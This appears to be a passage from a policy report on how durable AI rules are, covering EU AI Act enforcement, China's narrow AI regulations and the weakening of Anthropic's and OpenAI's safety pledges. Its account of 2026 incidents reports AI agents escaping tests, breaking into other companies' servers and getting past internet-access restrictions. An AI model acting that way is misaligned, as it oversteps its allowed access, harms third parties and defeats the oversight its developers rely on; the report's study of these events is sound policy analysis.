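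The Commission's language was tougher than its actions. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On October 9, dpa reported that the Commission had asked companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms for information. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. That probably overstated the formal position, because in November Virkkunen still described an investigation as a possible later step.

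She was speaking to journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the first requests, and on November 6 the AI Office had sent them more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

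Virkkunen said that the two companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious weakness because the system relies on developers to report their own failures. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims and to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

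By early December 2026, no fine, model evaluation, binding commitment or market restriction under these powers had become public. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to act. It opened its first formal case under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine in that case.

### Models that escape from a test

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a strong legal defense. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the incidents therefore fall outside the Act.

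Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official read the exemption more narrowly. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

The Act gives some support for this, since it requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Both companies already sell advanced models in the EU, so the Commission can examine their safety practices in general. But a court could decide that the duty begins only when a company puts that particular model on the market. If so, the Commission would have little power over a dangerous model until its developer released it.

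### What the Commission can soften

The Commission could weaken several of these duties without winning a vote in Parliament.

A later version of the Code could require fewer tests or allow vaguer reports, and the companies have a regular say in how it is applied through a taskforce of signatories that the AI Office chairs. But a shorter code would not necessarily be weaker. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk and the final text has ten, partly because some were merged. For example, the draft's separate commitment on outside assessors became part of the final rules on evaluating models.

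The Commission's guidelines help determine who counts as a developer. Under the July 2025 version, a firm that modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Raising the fraction to a half would raise the threshold to 1.5 × 10²⁵ and free firms between the two thresholds from those duties.

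The Commission could raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ operations by delegated act, which would match the American state laws and free some developers from the extra duties. It may eventually have a good reason to do so, because as computation gets cheaper, more models will pass 10²⁵ operations, including some far from the frontier. It could still designate a dangerous model below the new threshold as posing systemic risk, but it would have to make a case for each one.

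The Commission's choice of whom to investigate is the hardest part of enforcement for outsiders to see. Virkkunen said the first requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This is a sensible use of a small staff, but a cooperative company may avoid formal questions that others must answer.

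The Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, provides a partial check. By majority vote, it can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. With the support of a third of its members, it can also propose that the Commission request information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse.

### Pressure from industry and Washington

The open letter that Mistral's chief executive and other European business leaders signed in July 2025 asked for a pause in both the GPAI and high-risk duties. The Commission refused, the GPAI duties began a month later, and Mistral signed the Code anyway. In September, while the Commission considered a "stop the clock" proposal, Virkkunen still opposed delaying the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The Commission's proposal in November would delay the high-risk duties but leave the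 GPAI dates unchanged.

Vice President JD Vance criticized European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. The Commission published the Code less than three months later. The letter may have influenced the wording, but the drafters had already helped companies in March, when their draft dropped key performance indicators that would have given regulators fixed measures of compliance.

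Trade then became the main source of American pressure. In an August 2025 joint statement, the United States and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without mentioning the AI Act. Days later, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminum to changes in the EU's digital rules. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus five days earlier, so his demand cannot have caused the proposal, although earlier American pressure may have contributed.

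None of this visibly changed the GPAI duties or their dates. American pressure could also make the Commission slower to investigate or fine American companies, which would be harder to detect. The pressure did not stop the Commission from questioning OpenAI and Anthropic twice. After Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement, hoping he would be easier to persuade, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes.

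Company lobbying probably affected the Code more than the Act, because developers took part in drafting the Code. Their influence is hard to separate from the experts' own wish for a shorter, more practical text. Meta gained less than it might seem by refusing to sign the Code, because the Act still applies to it.

### Why the dates held

The systemic-risk duties may have kept their dates because they apply to only a handful of developers, most of them American. The high-risk duties would have affected employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe, whereas few European governments had a national company to protect from the systemic-risk duties. This probably helped, but the developers affected are also among the richest companies in the world and had the US government's support. Nor does it explain why the basic duties kept their dates, since those apply to more companies. A year after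 the basic duties began, more than 30 companies had yet to publish their training summaries.

Another possible explanation is that the duties were already in force when lawmakers negotiated the Omnibus. Suspending a rule that companies have paid to follow is harder than postponing one that has never applied. But the *Digital Omnibus on AI* weakened the requirement for staff training in AI, which had applied since February 2025. The Commission's power to fine GPAI developers had not yet taken effect during the negotiations. Lawmakers could have postponed it along with the high-risk duties but did not. The timing also cannot explain why the GPAI duties survived the July 2025 letter, which came before they applied.

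The large developers had also already adopted similar practices, so the safety duties required less change from them than from a company starting from nothing. xAI's decision to accept the safety chapter but reject the transparency and copyright chapters supports this explanation. But the copyright and training-summary duties were not delayed either, even though many developers disliked them and had not published such summaries before.

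Each explanation accounts for part of the result, but the difference in preparation fits the evidence better. The Code was ready and the Commission was the only regulator for GPAI developers under these rules, so they could not complain about late standards or missing regulators. Companies that want to postpone the August 2027 deadline for older models will therefore need a different argument from the one used to delay the high-risk duties.

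## China's postponed AI law and the narrower rules made in its place

China has promised a general AI law since 2023 but has never published an official draft. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the government had repealed or suspended any of the narrower rules its agencies had issued in the meantime. These rules mainly control what AI services show the public and place few binding duties on developers to prevent a catastrophe.

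### The law in the legislative plans

Two bodies publish yearly plans that mention the law. The State Council lists the bills its ministries are preparing, and the NPC Standing Committee lists the bills it expects to consider. The lists can differ. In 2026, the Trademark Law was on the Standing Committee's list but not on the State Council's.

The State Council listed a draft AI law in 2023 and again in 2024. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that the draft was a "preparatory" item. Ministries are supposed to work on preparatory bills but need not submit them that year, so the law never had a deadline.

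In 2025 the State Council removed the draft from its list and promised instead to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", according to Geopolitechs (2025). (Other translations use "healthy" for "sound".) In a plan published the same day, the Standing Committee asked the relevant departments to research and draft AI legislation promptly, but set no date for considering it.

In May 2026 the State Council strengthened its language, promising to accelerate "comprehensive legislation". *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean* (Zhang, 2026) reported this as the first confirmation that China was drawing up a comprehensive AI law. But the State Council's list of bills, translated in the National Law Review, still included no AI bill, even among its preparatory items. It did include laws on cybercrime and elderly care and changes to the Blood Donation Law. The Standing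 Committee's 2026 plan, which Legal Daily quotes, was almost the same as its 2025 plan.

Officials repeated the promise in 2026, in slightly different words. In March, the Standing Committee's annual report mentioned only further research on AI legislation (Cao and Jiang, *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*, 2026). Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong said China would accelerate that research (Xinhua, *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026). In May, her deputy, Wu Zeng, called comprehensive AI legislation a priority for the year (Global Times, 2026).

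On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said the government would accelerate "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that the country still had no national AI law. Three days later the Standing Committee ended a session without passing one. In that session it passed three new laws, revised the Water Law and amended 15 others. It also ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

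China has not necessarily abandoned the law. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argued in May 2025 that the new wording did not make the law less urgent. She pointed out that bills often leave the plans and come back. For example, the government repeatedly added and removed a regulation protecting children online before adopting it. Her examples show that a bill can be adopted after being dropped, though she chose ones that ended that way. She also has a stake in the law, having helped write one of the unofficial drafts.

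Progress is less evident inside the legislature. NPC deputies keep proposing an AI law, and the committees that receive their proposals report on them each year. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2026) lists the AI law among the closely watched bills on which those reports gave no meaningful update.

### Why it has taken so long

Many Chinese legal experts say it is too early for a general law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that the right time depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing rules are working. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, said that trying to write perfect rules early is "unrealistic and potentially stifling", according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026).

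Others worry more about burdening industry. Nick Chan, an NPC deputy and Hong Kong lawyer, told China Daily that court cases had shown that AI development should not be overly restricted. Caixin reported that companies have complained that they already face duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that it would be "genuinely surprised" if the NPC adopted anything like the EU's AI Act.

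Another explanation is that China prefers to try narrow rules first. Zhi describes the approach as "small, fast and flexible" lawmaking, with a single AI law to follow once conditions are right. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) cites Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer in Zhejiang province, as saying that adding AI clauses to existing laws was more practical because a comprehensive law was not ready.

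Local governments are part of this experiment. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed laws to promote the AI industry in 2022. In 2026, two provinces and six cities were working on their own, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the state news magazine Liaowang. The drafts mostly promote the industry, but like the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws, they also require an assessment before high-risk AI goes into use and disclosure for lower-risk AI. Jiangsu's draft would give people a right to an explanation when an algorithm affects their interests in fields such as health care, finance and justice.

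The people Liaowang interviewed said that even with local laws, China still needed national law on questions such as who is liable when AI hurts someone. The NPC deputy Quan Heng similarly argued in 2025 that local rules rank too low to deal with technology used nationwide.

Rivalry among agencies may also have slowed the law. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, wrote in 2023 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led on AI rules. He thought its position might weaken as the rules moved beyond online content, and said the Ministry of Science and Technology was also important. He wrote this before the delay, so it is evidence that the agencies competed, but not that their competition slowed the law.

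The preference for narrow rules has the most evidence, because China has kept issuing them. But ministries were already making narrow rules when the State Council first listed the bill in 2023, so the preference does not explain why the council dropped the bill in 2025. Concern for industry explains the timing somewhat better. The 2025 wording was about AI's healthy development, and Zhi wants lawmakers to begin by removing obstacles to the industry. This explanation is only an inference, because the plan gave no reason for the change.

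### What the scholars' drafts propose

Several groups of scholars, some of whom advise the government, have written full drafts of an AI law. These drafts have no official status, but they show what a Chinese law could require of frontier developers.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui published its first model law in August 2023 and has revised it since. Under it, a national AI authority would keep a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI. Developers and providers would need a permit for AI on the list, but would only have to register other AI. The team also proposed extra duties for developers of foundation models, roughly what the EU's AI Act calls general-purpose models.

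Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and scholars from other institutions published a rival draft in March 2024. It has no general permit system but puts stricter safety duties, such as regular risk assessments, on "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. Of the drafts, this one has the provision most similar to the thresholds in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, although it leaves the government to set the level.

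Quan's proposal sorts AI applications into four groups: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and low-risk. This looks much like the EU's system for AI applications. The published summary has no separate category for the most capable models.

The newest draft came from Zhejiang University in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) presents it mainly as an answer to everyday disputes, such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission. The draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance requirements and the burden on small firms.

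The three proposals would impose different requirements on a Chinese laboratory that trained a model with more computation than any before it and planned to offer it as a general assistant. The Academy's draft would require a permit only if the authority had put such models on the negative list. The 2024 university draft would add safety duties if the model exceeded the government's threshold, but would not require permission to release it. Quan's proposal would base the laboratory's duties mainly on what customers did with the model.

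The official wording barely indicates which approach the government prefers. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that Wang Hongyu, who works on legislation for the Standing Committee, set out new priorities in an article that spring while keeping to earlier policy thinking. A permit system would conflict more with the government's current emphasis on helping the industry than a threshold would.

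### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

While the general AI law was on hold, the Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. It passed the amendments on October 28, 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. The draft it had first considered in September, less than two months earlier, did not mention AI. Lawmakers added the article after suggestions from members and the public, according to Caixin Global.

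The new Article 20 mostly lists things the government will do. According to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) and the law firm Linklaters (2025), the state is to support basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to promote training data and computing infrastructure. It is also to improve ethical standards, strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, and tighten safety supervision.

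The article therefore gives developers no specific duties, such as testing models, publishing safety plans or reporting incidents. The legislature's spokesman, Wang Xiang, called it a "framework provision", according to a summary by the research firm China Policy.

The amendment also raised the law's penalties, which has made the AI article look tougher than it is. A company can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for violations with especially serious consequences, and a responsible individual up to 1 million yuan. Regulators can fine many violators without first giving them a chance to correct the problem. But Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* (2025) explains that these fines punish failures of network security. A laboratory could be fined for leaking a huge amount of personal data from badly protected servers,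 but it would not break Article 20 by releasing a dangerous model from well-protected ones.

The article may still matter later. Zhang Yanlai said it gives future AI safety rules the legal foundation that ministries need to impose new obligations. A ministry that wanted to require risk assessments for frontier models could now cite a national law that mentions AI risk assessment, but it would still have to write the rule.

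### The rules on particular services

The binding duties are in departmental rules. The table lists the main ones.

| Rule | Issuing bodies | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Cyberspace Administration, industry and police ministries, market regulator | March 1, 2022 | Let users turn off personalized recommendations; register influential algorithms |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | Cyberspace Administration, industry and police ministries | January 10, 2023 | Label material that could mislead people; check users' identities |
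| Generative AI | Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies | August 15, 2023 | Prevent banned content; use lawful training data; assess and register influential services |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Cyberspace Administration, industry and police ministries, broadcasting regulator | September 1, 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data |
| Human-like services | Cyberspace Administration issued the draft | July 15, 2026 | Protect users of AI that simulates a personality and forms emotional ties |

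China made each rule in response to a product that was already popular or about to be. AI companions were already a business when the Cyberspace Administration published its draft rule on human-like services on December 27, 2025. The draft covered AI that imitates human personality and has "emotional interactions with the public", according to the legal publisher Chambers. The final rule took effect less than seven months after the draft.

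This speed is an advantage of narrow rules, and it makes the lack of a general law matter less. It also means the rules cover what ordinary people encounter. None of the five rules sets a threshold based on computation or requires a plan for preventing mass casualties.

Liaowang also mentions a trial measure on ethics reviews for AI research. It may apply more directly to frontier development than the five rules in the table because it covers research as well as finished services. But under China's existing system for such reviews, a committee inside the company or university does most of the reviewing.

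### How the agencies softened the generative AI rule

The generative AI measures are the most important of these rules for large models, and the agencies weakened them considerably before they took effect. The draft came out five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies and scholars objected that no developer could meet some of its requirements.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
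|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Output should be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Security assessment before launch | All public services | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people |
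| A model that produces banned content | Retrain it within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct it and report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
| Users' real identities | Required | Not mentioned |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan under the measures themselves | Only those in other laws |
| AI not offered to the public | Not clearly exempt | Exempt |
| "Core socialist values" | Required | Required |

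The final text is much easier to obey than the draft, as the change to the accuracy requirement shows. Under the draft, a wrong answer from a chatbot, such as the wrong date for a battle, could have put its provider in breach, however careful the provider had been. Every chatbot makes mistakes, so every provider would have been in breach. Under the final text, the regulator would have to ask whether the provider had taken effective measures against errors.

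Some of the other concessions are smaller than they look. Many providers still had to check users' identities because the synthetic media rule already required it. The phrase about influencing public opinion is broad enough to cover most popular chatbots.

The exemption for AI not offered to the public matters most for frontier risk, because a laboratory can train a model and use it internally for months without coming under the generative AI measures. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to address the risks of internal use.

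The agencies made concessions on accuracy, fines and deadlines but kept the political requirement. Providers still must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or spreads banned information.

### What has changed since 2023

The generative AI measures have lasted more than three years under their "interim" title, and the government still applies them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of November 20, reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed registration by October 31, including 133 in September and October. Another 955 applications that use a registered model had gone through a simpler local procedure. These figures show that the system is active, but not how strict it is, because the notice does not include how many applicants failed or gave up.

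In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator announced penalties for generative AI services, which Geopolitechs called the first disclosed case of its kind. Three companies had put services back online without approval or adequate safeguards after the regulator ordered them offline. The violations in the campaign all concerned content or personal data, and included cloning a user's voice without consent and producing pornographic images.

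Most later changes have added duties. The 2025 labelling rule turned brief requirements in the two earlier rules into detailed instructions and came with a mandatory technical standard. The human-like services rule put new duties on companies that the generative AI measures already covered. The State Council's 2026 plan includes a revision of its main regulation on internet information services. That regulation ranks above all these rules, so revising it could change what they require.

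Officials have also reduced companies' legal exposure without amending any of the rules. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued its first document devoted to AI disputes, 24 articles of guidance reproduced by Mondaq. When a chatbot damages someone's reputation or privacy, the guidance generally makes the provider liable if it fails to act after the victim complains. Under the guidance, training a model on personal information that people have made public is usually lawful, within reasonable limits, unless they have clearly refused.

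The National Data Administration proposed something similar on November 26, in opinions on data for AI that are still in draft, Xinhua reported. A company that had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions could argue on that basis for reduced liability or none. If its training data later turned out to be unlawful, it would have to accept the legal consequences but might still keep its rights in the model, according to the text on the technology site ITHome. The generative AI measures require lawful training data, so the proposal would reduce the consequences of breaking that requirement.

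By the most visible measures, China's targeted rules have therefore been more stable than Colorado's act or the EU's high-risk duties, since they started on their announced dates and remain in force. This is partly because the Chinese agencies made their largest concessions before the generative AI rule took effect, within three months and largely out of public view, while Colorado and the EU made theirs in public after their laws had passed.

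### Content control and catastrophic risk

Whether China's rules last depends heavily on their purpose. The Communist Party has controlled published content for decades and has extended that control to each new medium, so companies have little chance of persuading it to exempt AI. Even the National Data Administration's draft, which is mostly meant to help AI companies get data, includes a rule against generating content that endangers national security or goes against "mainstream values".

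The technical standards show the same priority. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a document on how to assess a generative AI service before registration. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

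The same document warned providers about AI that could deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help people make malware and biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these dangers, though it did set an exact limit on politically unacceptable answers. In 2025 most of the document's requirements became a national standard, which is officially voluntary.

China's fullest official account of catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same committee published in September 2024. Version 2.0 followed a year later. The Framework discusses the loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with more ordinary problems such as cyberattacks and misleading content. It recommends measures for developers, service providers and users.

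The Framework is not binding and sets no penalties. It may still influence companies, because the committee that wrote it also writes the standards regulators use, and a recommendation can later become a requirement. *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the industry ministry (MIIT) issued with three other agencies, set out plans for more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026 and covered safety among other subjects.

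Chinese leaders seem to take these dangers more seriously than the binding rules suggest. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In 2026, Liaowang wrote that recent reports of AI agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training had made it more urgent to keep AI under human control. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of an AI system. If the government acts on frontier risk, a standard would be the quickest way.

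Under the current rules, if a Chinese laboratory's agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the Cybersecurity Law would cover the break-in. But if the laboratory had not yet offered the model to the public, the generative AI measures would not have applied, and none of the five rules would have required the laboratory to check beforehand whether the agent could escape.

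Companies have promised to fill some of that gap. On November 4, 2026, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 17 other organizations published a pact on AI agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). They committed to assess risks, monitor agents in operation and cut them off when they behave abnormally. The signatories describe the pact as self-discipline, so breaking it would not in itself be illegal.

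## Company safety pledges under competition

A company can withdraw a safety pledge without anyone else's consent, so pledges show how long a rule lasts when it isn't law. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the best-known pledge, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic and OpenAI still paused some training that summer, after their agents got into other organizations' systems without permission.

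### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a plan of this kind. The policy matched dangerous capabilities with safeguards. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further. The company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

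Anthropic's safety pledge had an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. From 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding.

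Anthropic also made smaller changes to its safety policy. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, according to its log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below. Two months later, it changed its next security standard so that the standard no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, and it began applying that standard the same month.

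Since its third version took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required a delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

- Anthropic is ahead. It has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
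- Its rivals are careful. It has "strong evidence that all competitors" with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It must delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

One company near the frontier with weak safeguards is enough to free Anthropic from any duty to delay such a model. Suppose Anthropic is a month from finishing one and cannot yet show that it is safe. Two rivals are also a month away, one with strong safeguards and one with weak ones. The first condition is not met because the rivals are close, and the second is not met because one has weak safeguards, so Anthropic may go ahead. If that rival fell two years behind, Anthropic would have to match the other's safeguards before releasing the model.

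Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It published a list of safety goals as well, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments".

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge was competition. It argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic admitted in the policy itself that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore dropped the pledge because it expected a pause to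 put it at a competitive disadvantage, before competition had forced the choice.

Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons in its announcement. First, tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Second, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

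Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might. He accepted that people could easily have thought the promise was firmer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for its openness about the change but argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other later.

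Karnofsky is right about the text, but that does not answer Mowshowitz. A pledge is useful to rivals and governments only if they can plan around it, and they can't if the company will withdraw it once keeping it looks expensive. Williams and Freund were more favorable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest weaker policy to a strong one it would not follow. They also saw that the old design gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards. But they worried that other companies would copy Anthropic's retreat without publishing similar reports.

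### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had already written competition into its own policy. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, models with "High" capability in a dangerous field need adequate safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

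- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is weakest in the most important case, when the rival has no safeguards at all, because almost any filter would then satisfy it. That leaves the first condition as the main constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. OpenAI could argue that once anyone can get help with a cyberattack from the rival's model, a second model adds little risk. That would be wrong if OpenAI's model were better at helping with attacks, or if the rival later fixed or withdrew its own.

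Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticized the framework more broadly, saying it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under the clause. In one respect the clause is still firmer than Anthropic's new policy, because OpenAI has to announce and justify a move down from its usual level. Anthropic starts from a lower level and moves up only if its lead or its rivals' conduct requires it.

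### The pauses of 2026

In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The pause is consistent with OpenAI's written pledge, which calls for safeguards while a Critical model is being developed.

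On August 18, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*). Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In 2025 it had expected, but not firmly promised, to update the document before any model became Critical. It classed Astra as Critical on September 1, so meeting that expectation required an update within two weeks of the August 18 disclosure.

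Anthropic disclosed its own pauses at the end of August. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had stopped some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models, and it planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The two conditions for delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* do not appear to have required these pauses. In April, the company had added a line clarifying that it might also pause in other cases, and by July the wording was that it "would strongly consider pausing" (version 3.4).

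OpenAI's new controls failed on September 20, when another agent got past restrictions on its internet access. Kahn (*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026) reported a second pause, this time covering all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models. OpenAI said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it. It also said it would never resume training the model involved (Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

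OpenAI resumed work on October 1, after finishing its investigation and upgrades, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). Both that report and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* put the pause at 11 days. That count seems to start from the incident, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It decided on the wider pause afterwards, so that pause was probably shorter.

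| Pause or promise | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Much of it still paused on August 18; release of Astra began on September 3 |
| OpenAI: one kind of training, for two weeks | Ended |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Resumed on October 1 |
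| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; OpenAI still gave it as an example of a model held back on November 18 |
| Anthropic: some higher-risk training | Paused for several weeks; no end date known |
| Both: outside evaluators working inside the company | Promised in September; unclear whether any have started |

The evaluators were Anthropic's idea. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to admitting them regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. If the evaluators arrive, they could check some of what the public now has to take on trust, including whether OpenAI met its conditions for restarting.

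OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It now asks for "safety cases", documented arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. 凤凰网 reported that the company has also built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These pauses are limited evidence against Anthropic's February argument, which was about one company stopping for a long time while careless rivals continued. The two companies disclosed similar failures in July and both paused some training that summer, so neither fell far behind the other, and the pauses were short. Still, the companies gave something up by pausing, and no outsider had the power to make them pause. They stopped because they had publicly lost control of their own systems, whereas the trigger in Anthropic's original pledge was a test result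 that predicted danger.

### The White House accord and its predecessors

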